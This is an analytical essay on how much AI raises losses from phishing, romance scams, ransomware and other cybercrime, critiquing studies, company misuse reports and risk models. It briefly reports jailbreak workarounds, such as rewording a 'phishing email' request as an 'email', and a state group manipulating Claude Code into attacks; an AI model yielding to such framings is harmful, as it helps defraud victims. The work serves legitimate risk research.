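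Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested older people, who report some of the largest fraud losses. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful. No group received emails written by people, so the experiment measures how susceptible these volunteers were, but not uplift. We also can't compare the 11% with the 54% in the university study, because the people and the emails both differed.

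These experiments also leave out most of the defences. Heiding and colleagues had to rewrite their generic spam until email programs stopped blocking it. In a separate test, they used the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect phishing, and it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a filter that blocked one legitimate email in ten would pass such a test about 15% of the time. But a mail provider that could detect phishing this well with few false alarms could cancel much of the gain that AI gives to phishers.

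### A week of conversation

Romance scams depend on weeks of messages rather than one click. Gressel and colleagues simulated part of one with 22 volunteers, who each spent a week texting two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day. One stranger was a person and the other an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were people. The agent made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

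Ten people (about 46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for trust and sent it most of their messages. One called talking to it "almost addictive".

Only six more volunteers installed the AI's app than the human's. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps, which Gressel and colleagues do not report. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and 18% of the time if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different kinds of app, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool.

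The comparison with real scams is even weaker. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who did the job as part of their normal work, while real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas many real targets drop out early. Because the app they were asked to install was free, the researchers warn against reading 46% as a forecast of how many people would hand over money.

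The experiment does show that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly relationship for a week without most people concluding that it was a machine. AI companies could not easily prevent this by filtering what their models write. Three commercial filters correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance-scam conversations, because messages that build trust look like ordinary kindness. Phishing emails are similarly hard to block. Most models that refused to write a "phishing email" would write the same thing when Heiding and colleagues asked for an "email". If the text is this hard to stop, something else must limit losses.

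### Why a stolen password is not stolen money

For fraud that uses stolen bank passwords, that limit is getting the money out. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley argued that thieves already had far more passwords than they could use. They developed the argument in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011).

American rules make banks refund consumers for unauthorised transfers, minus at most $50 if the customer reports the loss promptly. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, any dishonest customer could move their own savings there, claim to have been robbed and collect a refund. Banks therefore allow only online transfers that they can trace and reverse.

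To get around this, a thief recruits a *money mule*, often by advertising a work-from-home job. The thief sends the mule $9,000 from the victim's account. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. That payment is irreversible because the mule makes it in person and signs for it. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses $8,100. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

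The journalist Brian Krebs, who claimed to have interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most received only one transfer. A single network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using them all would have taken about 300,000 mules. The network-equipment maker Cisco suggested there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small reduction in stolen passwords "will not reduce fraud at all". By the same reasoning, a small increase in stolen passwords would not increase fraud.

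They also cite the low price of stolen logins, which sellers offered for a few per cent of the account balance or less. That evidence is weaker, because nobody had seen the sales and many of the offers may have been fake. The blog post *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) relays another objection from Krebs, that the main losers were small and medium-sized businesses, which did not have consumers' right to a refund. This greatly affects who bears the loss, but the thief still needs a mule to collect the money.

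In an invented example, a gang gets 2,000 clicks a month, and a tenth of them yield a working bank password. The gang has 20 mules, who can each make one transfer. AI-written emails then double the clicks.

| | Before AI | Clicks double | Clicks double and AI also recruits 20% more mules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Working passwords | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Mules | 20 | 20 | 24 |
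| Average transfer | $9,000 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Money stolen | $180,000 | $198,000 | $237,600 |

With more passwords to choose from, the gang picks accounts with more money in them, so the average transfer rises by 10%. Doubling the clicks therefore increases losses by 10%. A modest improvement in recruiting mules increases losses by more than twice as much, but none of these experiments tested whether AI writes better job advertisements for mules.

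Banks can also stop a scam. One of the 12 older people who clicked in the 2025 study, a retired doctor aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen that a real scam had nearly succeeded shortly before, but the bank declined the payment.

### When labour is the limit

Florêncio and Herley confined their argument to thefts from American consumers' bank accounts. The argument applies poorly when victims send the money themselves, because the bank can no longer treat the payment as unauthorised. Mules are often still involved. RUSI, a British security think tank, describes victims of authorised push payment fraud paying into mules' accounts. But a victim who pays in cryptocurrency can send it straight to the offender, and no bank can reverse the payment.

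Losses of this kind are now much larger. Americans reported losing about $360 million to account takeovers in 2025, a twentieth of what they lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud. A bottleneck that limits account takeovers may do little to limit investment fraud.

Scams built on conversation may be limited mainly by the number of people available to hold the conversations. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the about 300 staff in one division in Myanmar worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly using scripts. Once a victim trusted them, they handed the conversation to senior staff, who took the money.

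Suppose such a gang has 100 people chatting. Each of them wins the trust of four victims a year, and half of those victims go on to pay an average of $50,000:

100 × 4 × 50% × $50,000 = $10 million

A chatbot then lets each worker hold twice as many conversations with no loss of quality. The number of trusting victims doubles from 400 to 800, and losses double to $20 million, provided the senior staff have time for all 800. If they can manage only 500, losses stop at $12.5 million and their time becomes the new bottleneck. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs kept this last stage for their most skilled people and thought it too important to automate.

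Labour may not be the limit even here. The same insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than using a model. If workers are that cheap, a gang that wanted to hold twice as many conversations could already have bought or coerced more people, so something else may be holding it back, such as the supply of lonely people with savings. AI would matter more for languages the workers don't speak, or if police raids made large compounds too risky to run. A gang may also use AI to halve its workforce and steal no more than before, although fewer people might then suffer forced labour.

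Trials of AI for automation, such as having one worker answer several victims at once, came up in fewer than 35% of the 34 interviews, which took place in 2024 and 2025. Gressel and colleagues had no reports of AI running a whole scam. Cheaper and better models since then could have changed whether automation is worthwhile for the gangs, and repeating the interviews now would be more useful than measuring click rates again.

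### The deepfakes people expected

Studying the wrong crime can distort an estimate as badly as choosing the wrong baseline. Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that this happened with deepfakes. Researchers prepared for fake videos of politicians that would swing elections or destroy trust in video evidence. Of 389 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 that each covered a specific kind of deepfake, 276 focused on public figures' faces. Only one dealt mainly with fake intimate images of private people, and none with detecting a cloned voice during a live phone call.

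There is no documented case of a fake video deciding a major election in 2024. Such an effect would be hard to prove, though, even if a video influenced many voters. Preparations may also have limited the harm, but Raza finds little sign of this, because journalists and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes without detection software.

Serious harm has appeared outside fraud. In South Korea, fake sexual images spread through more than 500 schools in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect where the charity looked, but a 260-fold increase is hard to explain that way alone. AI's causal role is clearer here than in most fraud, because few people could have made such videos without it.

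Raza's claims about money are less well supported. The paper refers to losses "in the billions" from fraud using synthetic media and cites the FBI, whose entire AI category came to $893 million. It also calls voice-clone scams the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss. The FBI puts 2025 losses from "distress" scams, in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. The true figure could be much larger if many victims never realised the voice was fake, but the complaints don't support a total in the billions. Raza describes the paper's account of harm as directional, and it is more convincing on which harms appeared than on their size.

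Money is a poor measure of some of these harms. Among the 2025 complaints that referred to AI, the FBI counted 214 about crimes against children, with total reported losses of $9,866.

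## What can be seen of criminals' own use of AI

The pharmacy spammers' leaked financial records showed what every customer paid. Nobody has published anything like them for a gang that uses AI. The closest substitutes are AI companies' logs, which record what offenders asked a model to do but seldom what they earned from it. Other evidence comes from forums where offenders discuss AI and from two public databases that collect news reports of harm involving AI.

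### Logs of banned accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About 560 accounts (67.3%) had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reported in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

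The two-thirds figure covers only AI users whom Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many hackers write malware with AI. Anthropic also left out banned accounts with too little detail to assess. If it had banned 2,000 accounts in all, the share that had written attack tools could range from 28%, if none of the other 1,168 had done so, to 86%, if all of them had.

Counting techniques is also a poor way to measure harm. Anthropic gave Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, similar data on 793 offenders. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median offender sought help with about 15 techniques and the most active with 40 to 50. But an offender who tries 40 techniques without success does less damage than one who succeeds with a single technique. Verizon concluded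 that AI's main effect was to automate and scale up methods that were already well documented.

Case studies come closer to describing harm, though they may not show how much victims lost. Anthropic described an extortion campaign in its August 2025 report. In such cases, the number of victims and the size of the demands are easier to find in a log than the amount paid. If an offender demands $200,000 from each of 20 firms and three pay in full, the demands total $4 million and the ransoms paid total $600,000. The direct losses also include the cost of repairs at all 20 firms, which the offender's conversations with a model would not show.

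In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into attacking large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies with little human help. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate for such uses. Both accounts could be right, because a model can carry out most of a campaign even if few of its attacks succeed.

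OpenAI's reports have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but a "network" could be a handful of accounts or hundreds. Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI has been actively banning users if they’re suspected of malicious activities* that one report mentioned banning "dozens" of accounts without giving a total or a time frame. Even OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which covers networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, refers to "what appear to be attempts to defraud people".

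Each company also sees only part of an offender's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that offenders may use different models at different stages. In one case from that year, OpenAI banned a Cambodian network that used both ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to pose as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Adding two companies' totals counts such a network twice if both ban it and omits it if neither notices it.

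OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate is based on internal signals and can count only the scam use that OpenAI recognises. If the company recognised half of it, the true ratio would be at most 1.5 to one. The two uses also differ in scale, since checking a suspicious message protects one person, while a scammer can send one script to thousands.

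AI companies mostly conclude that AI makes familiar crimes faster. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks". The latest collection of cases, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reporters drew different lessons from it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* put the cyberattacks under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", while CyberScoop reported that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. Selected cases can illustrate either pattern without showing how common it is.

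### The 80% of ransomware

AI companies' logs can't show what share of all attacks involves AI, because they contain no attacks made without it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks (2,272 of 2,811) to "threat actors utilizing AI". The paper was written by two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for estimating cyber risk.

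The paper classified gangs instead of attacks, so it counted every attack by a gang it judged to use AI. The table combines the paper's yearly counts with the sources it cites for each gang.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI | Source cited for the gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
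| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's account of an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security company's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security company's research on "AI-powered ransomware" |

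The ten rows add up to 2,811, which the paper gives as the total number of recorded ransomware events. So the 80.83% is eight gangs' share of the attacks by ten gangs, and it leaves out every other gang. The paper also labels all ten "AI Associated" in its heading, which would make the share 100%.

The evidence for the eight is also thin. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found no definition of "AI-enabled" in the paper and no mention of AI in the government advisories it cited. FunkSec is the only gang whose source, judging by its title, described AI already in use. Counting FunkSec alone would give a share of 2.6%. A gang that uses AI may use it only to translate a ransom note, which would be a weak reason to call hundreds of attacks AI-driven.

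The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. Within the paper, a figure for attacks by gangs that use AI became the claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". An MIT Sloan blog post, quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

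In late October Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it gave no evidence that the gangs used AI. The paper described Emotet, a malware operation that police had dismantled years earlier, as AI-driven, and listed the 2017 outbreaks WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said he laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the method.

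MIT Sloan had taken the paper down by 31 October and replaced it with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also gave its blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. In a reply quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Siegel said that AI use in ransomware was increasing and "we should find a way to measure it". That is a reasonable aim, but the paper had presented the 80% figure as a finding in its subtitle.

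Critics could at least check this number themselves, whereas McAfee took three years to explain its trillion-dollar estimate. But the critics have not shown that the true share is close to zero. Beaumont has never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and hardly any of the ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, but criminals could have used AI without anyone noticing.

### What offenders tell each other

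Researchers can use forums to study offenders whom no company has caught. Hughes and colleagues used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained AI-related words. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

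The search returned 97,895 threads, but far fewer are about committing crimes with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt" and one matching post was enough to bring in a whole thread. The researchers had a language model sort the threads, and it put 97.3% in a category for everything unrelated to AI-assisted coding or hacking.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the sample to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. Dividing by the months covered gives about 2,600 new threads a month before the first cut-off and 11,000 a month after it. This shows only that many more threads contained those words, though a headline could misreport it as a quadrupling of criminal use of AI. They make no such claim.

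Reports by the press and security companies had focused on "Dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as having no safety rules. On the forums, many people asked for free access to them, but few described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. Interest in these products declined after early 2024, and forum members turned to bypassing mainstream models' safeguards. By late 2024, they were complaining that most methods stopped working within a week.

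People who could already program found AI useful, mostly for ordinary coding and often in their legitimate jobs. Beginners got little from it and still relied on ready-made scripts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software vulnerability.

AI was more widely used in businesses that depended on volume and were already heavily automated. Forum members used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, write e-books, and run social media bots and romance scams. These schemes often earned little, and members described doing a lot of manual work to make the results pass as human. AI also took business from some of them. Romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, and website owners complained that Google's AI summaries had cut their traffic. An estimate of uplift that counts only what offenders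 do with AI would miss these losses.

Forums also list prices, which are easier to compare over time than boasts. In 2023 one seller offered fake nude images of real women at $1 each or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see whether safeguards are working, since a service that anyone can get free from a mainstream model should become hard to sell. But prices also depend on demand and competition between sellers, so researchers would need a second source to explain a fall.

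From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did. Many then announced a finished project and complained that they couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI had not disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime in any major way up to mid-2026.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's 2025 statement that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime", but the two groups were looking at different people. Anthropic's investigators pick out sophisticated cases, while the Cambridge archive covers forums that anyone can join. Suppose 9,990 out of 10,000 offenders gain nothing from AI and ten gain a great deal. A random sample of forum posts would probably miss the ten, and a threat report might describe almost no one else. Because losses from cybercrime are so unequal, those ten could account for much of the added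 harm.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had greatly helped offenders, someone would be selling tools or lessons on the forums. That argument is fairly strong for novices, who buy and share openly. It is weaker for organised fraud, because gangs that recruit through traffickers don't need to advertise their methods to strangers. The forums contained little practical discussion of deepfakes in commercial fraud, yet all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about scam gangs described daily use of ChatGPT.

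### When more incidents do not mean more risk

Incident databases cover every kind of harm from AI, including accidents. Mengesha and colleagues compared the two best known. The AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents, mostly based on news articles that volunteers submitted and editors checked. The OECD's monitor contained 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. The monitor's software gathers news stories and uses language models to sort them.

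Much of the difference comes from these methods. The OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a week later can become a new incident. A search for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

Both databases also miss most harm. Someone must notice it, connect it with AI, record it and tell a reporter, and then the database must pick up the story. Dramatic cases in English are the most likely to get through. Even a perfect record of harm could rise simply because more people were using AI:

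recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm separately from exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, and then comparing how fast each grows. Their clearest example is driverless cars in the United States. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. They call this pattern "mitigating". They would have called it "escalating" if crashes per mile had risen along with the mileage.

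They apply the same label to chatbots and self-harm, with less justification. They estimate that relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million while harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, which means the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. But they calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, so dividing one by the other only gives that rate back. The apparent improvement therefore depends on those tests and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved equally.

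The researchers mostly decline to give a label for crime. In Verizon's data, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches recorded across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knows how many attacks failed. Failed deepfake investment scams also went uncounted, since victims report some of the losses but no one counts the approaches people ignored.

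Better data would not fully solve this, because AI can increase the number of attempts. If offenders with AI send 300,000 fake invoices instead of 100,000 and the success rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, successful thefts rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Harm per attempt has fallen, so the label would be "mitigating" despite the 500 extra thefts. Mengesha and colleagues warn that total harm can grow under this label. For crime, that total matters more than the rate, because extra fraud attempts benefit only the offender, whereas extra miles in driverless cars take people where they want to go.

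### Records that would settle more

A gang's own server could show more than any of these sources, because it might hold both the gang's conversations with AI models and its financial records. If police seized one and shared its contents, researchers could compare the gang's income before and after it adopted AI. They would still have to allow for other changes, such as new staff or a rise in cryptocurrency prices.

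Companies could also link their logs to victims' losses. If a scam gang's logs contain the cryptocurrency addresses where victims send money, analysts could check whether payments to those addresses fall after the company bans the gang. If nothing else changed, a lasting drop of one-sixth would suggest that the model had raised the gang's income by 20%. But a gang that switched to a rival model might lose almost nothing, and one that changed addresses would seem to lose income when it had not.

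Even without loss figures, sharing samples would help estimate how many offenders the companies miss. In a hypothetical case, one company identifies 800 offenders, another identifies 600, and 120 appear on both lists. The second company has therefore found 15% of the first one's offenders. If it has also found 15% of all offenders, there are 600 ÷ 0.15 = 4,000 in total, and the two companies together have missed 2,720. Epidemiologists use this method to correct incomplete disease records. The estimated total is too low if offenders whom one company catches are also easier for the other to catch.

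New laws probably won't make data on criminals' use of AI public. The EU's AI Act requires that some serious incidents be reported to authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the collected reports. California's SB 53 covers only a few developers and very severe events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

Companies have good reasons to hold back some details. Explaining how they spotted an offender would help others avoid detection, logs can contain private information about victims and innocent users, and publication could interfere with a police investigation. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which protects these interests, but outsiders can't check its conclusions. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre handles a similar problem by licensing its forum archive to academic researchers through their universities.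 AI companies could offer researchers logs on the same terms, removing names and choosing a random sample of all banned accounts rather than the most striking cases.

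## Hacking: models that turn AI capability into expected damage

Logs and forums show what offenders already do with AI. To learn what a new system would add before anyone misuses it, developers also test its hacking skills. In the most common type of test, the system has to break into a small practice target and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The result is usually the percentage of flags it finds.

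That percentage doesn't measure harm, because every puzzle has a solution, often has only one target, and doesn't require the solver to collect a ransom. A system that improves from 20% to 40% might add nothing to cybercrime if criminals can already do everything in the newly solved puzzles, or a great deal if one of those puzzles covers the step that had been stopping them. To turn a score into an estimate of damage in dollars, someone has to estimate how many people would use the skill, how often they would succeed and what each success would cost the victim.

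### Ten gangs with 200 attacks each

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by researchers at SaferAI, makes those estimates for nine kinds of attack. Each risk model has the same form:

expected yearly harm = actors × attacks per actor × chance of success × loss per success

The report's worked example concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack firms with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Without AI, the harm is

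10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers explain where each number comes from. They start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger group, and assume that about 200 are ten-person gangs. They keep the 40% that target firms of this size, then the 40% that both steal and encrypt data, then the 29% that break in by the route the scenario covers. About ten gangs remain. The second 40% is doubtful. Three security companies reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases involved no encryption. Using 83% would roughly double the number of gangs and the estimated harm.

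The figure of 200 attacks a year was chosen after three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. The 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds is the product of nine probabilities, one for each necessary step, such as getting into the network (60%) and copying the data out (85%). The loss of $815,000 per victim consists of $650,000 for repairs and lost business and $165,000 for ransom, which assumes that about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

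With this much detail, readers can find problems that they couldn't see from the total alone. The model implies that each gang succeeds about 13 times a year. Records of LockBit and similar operations suggest three or four successes per affiliate, but the report treats an affiliate as a whole gang in one calculation and as a single person in another. If an affiliate is a person, a gang of ten has about 35 successes a year and the total harm is $285 million, compared with $29 million if an affiliate is a whole gang.

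### Checking the answer against criminals' income

The researchers then worked out what else would have to be true if their numbers were right, a check that the producers of the trillion-dollar totals seldom made.

Each gang would collect 200 × 0.064 × $165,000, or $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which is $210,000 per member before expenses. That is plausible for skilled criminals who could earn perhaps $30,000 a year in a legitimate job in Russia. One convicted LockBit affiliate extorted well above that rate, taking $1.9 million over about three years. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much as these gang members, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, compared with the just over $800 million that analysts traced for 2024.

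These checks would catch a large exaggeration. If the researchers had assumed 2,000 attacks per gang, their figures would have implied that each member took in $2.1 million a year and that ransoms worldwide exceeded $6 billion, more than seven times what analysts traced. Max Singer's check on the figures for heroin addicts' thefts worked the same way.

However, the checks test less of the model than they seem to, because both depend on the same figure of $210,000 per person. One compares it with wages, and the other multiplies it by the number of people in the trade. The number of gangs in the scenario cancels out, so the checks would give the same results with one gang or 40.

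The two checks also test only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated harm. The $650,000 for repairs and lost business comes from a survey by Sophos, which sells security products and asked firms about their most significant attack. A year earlier, Sophos had reported $1.5 million for firms in the same revenue range. Using that figure would raise the total to $213 million without changing the result of either check. Insurance claims for ransomware repairs would be a useful third check.

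### From a test score to a chance of success

To add AI to the risk model, the researchers used two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 flaws from real software. For each part of the model, they asked experts to estimate the number of gangs, the chance of success or the loss if an AI system could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

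The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each, then discuss them with the others and answer again. This took so much time that the researchers did it only for the ransomware example. For all nine scenarios, they had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer.

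The test score therefore only determines which set of judgements to use. No data link the hardest solved puzzle to the number of gangs in the world, and some of the connections are weak. The researchers tied the size of ransoms to Cybench because it includes puzzles about encryption, but they conceded that ransoms may have little to do with either test. The phishing scenario had the largest uplift from the AI of late 2025, though neither test measures persuasion.

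The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware example. I multiplied the probabilities of the nine steps to get the chance of success with AI.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $915,000 |
| Product | $104 million | about $260 million |

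The product of the rows is two and a half times as large, even though no single row doubles. The chance of success rises most because it is the product of the chances of success at nine steps. If AI made each step 10% more likely to succeed, the overall chance would go from 6.4% to 15%.

### Errors multiply too

Multiplying four uncertain factors widens the range here just as it did in Detica's estimate of stolen intellectual property. Suppose each factor could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which is optimistic for the number of gangs. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so four equal errors make one that is √4, or 2, times as large:

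3^√4 = 3² = 9

The product of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction, so $102 million becomes a range of $11 million to $920 million. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 81. Errors may well go in the same direction, because someone who overrates criminals' skill will probably also overestimate how often they attack and how often they succeed.

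The researchers' own range is a little wider. They ran 100,000 simulations with the simulated experts' answers for late-2025 AI, and 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. The most likely total was $103 million, but its closeness to the $102 million calculated without AI doesn't mean that AI added nothing. The $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely value of each input, while the $103 million is the most likely total across the simulations. These methods can give very different answers from the same inputs when a few very high results are possible. The table avoids this problem by using the same calculation in both columns, and the report does so by comparing averages.

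Averages depend on how unsure the experts are. If each threefold range is a 90% interval on a log-normal curve, the average total is about 2.4 times the median, because the high possibilities add more than the low ones subtract. An expert who keeps the same best guess but gives a narrower range therefore lowers the average. This helps explain why the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios but reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts expected AI tools to cause these attackers some friction, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, so part of the reduction reflects their confidence rather than any view about AI.

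In the one scenario the human experts assessed, they expected much more uplift than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups' estimates of the chance that a step would succeed differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. I would give the human estimates more weight, though there were only nine volunteers and one of them apparently overlooked the baseline.

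The ratio of harm with AI to harm without it can be more reliable than either total. If the researchers have the number of gangs wrong by the same factor of three in both totals, the error cancels in the ratio. But the added harm in dollars, which is the figure needed for a harm threshold, is still wrong by a factor of three. The researchers recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using them to compare risks and find where experts disagree.

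### What each phase of an attack costs

Another approach estimates the attacker's costs instead of the victim's losses. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack phases that used to need rare skills or a lot of time. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks to choose seven types of attack, then identified the phases that were hardest for attackers so that tests could measure how much AI helped with those.

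To find the expensive phases, they asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate how many working days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards without AI. They valued that time at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
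|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack code or message | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Controlling the hacked machines | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installing the attacker's software | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

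The $525,000 average is misleading because the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign dominates it. Without SolarWinds, the average falls to $16,500. The higher average covers all 13 attacks, so the final phase of SolarWinds must have cost about $6.6 million. Rodriguez and colleagues published both averages, so readers can use the lower one.

Each step's share of an attack's cost limits how much AI can save attackers on that step. If AI made preparation free, the typical attack would cost 36% less, and an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 56% more attacks. If it also made research on the target free, the same budget would cover a little over twice the original number of attacks. These are upper limits for attackers whose main constraint is money.

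Many attackers have other constraints. A phase that uses a tenth of the budget can still stop an attack if almost nobody knows how to do it, while an expensive phase may just require hiring more people. Cost shares don't distinguish between these cases, so neither does the 10% rule. The survey also covers only attacks that worked, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

Even a perfect cost estimate would leave the harm unknown, because halving the price of an attack does not necessarily double the number of attacks. The estimate is useful for choosing what to test. In early 2025 the DeepMind team gave 50 challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection and 6% on exploiting weaknesses, the skill most tests focused on. Someone who tested only how well the model exploited weaknesses would have missed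 where it was most useful to an attacker.

### Attacks too rare to average

Both approaches work best for attacks that happen often. A risk that does $1 billion of damage every year has the same expected annual cost as one with a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion. But only the second could reach a $100 billion threshold in a single incident, and several decades of records might not include such an incident.

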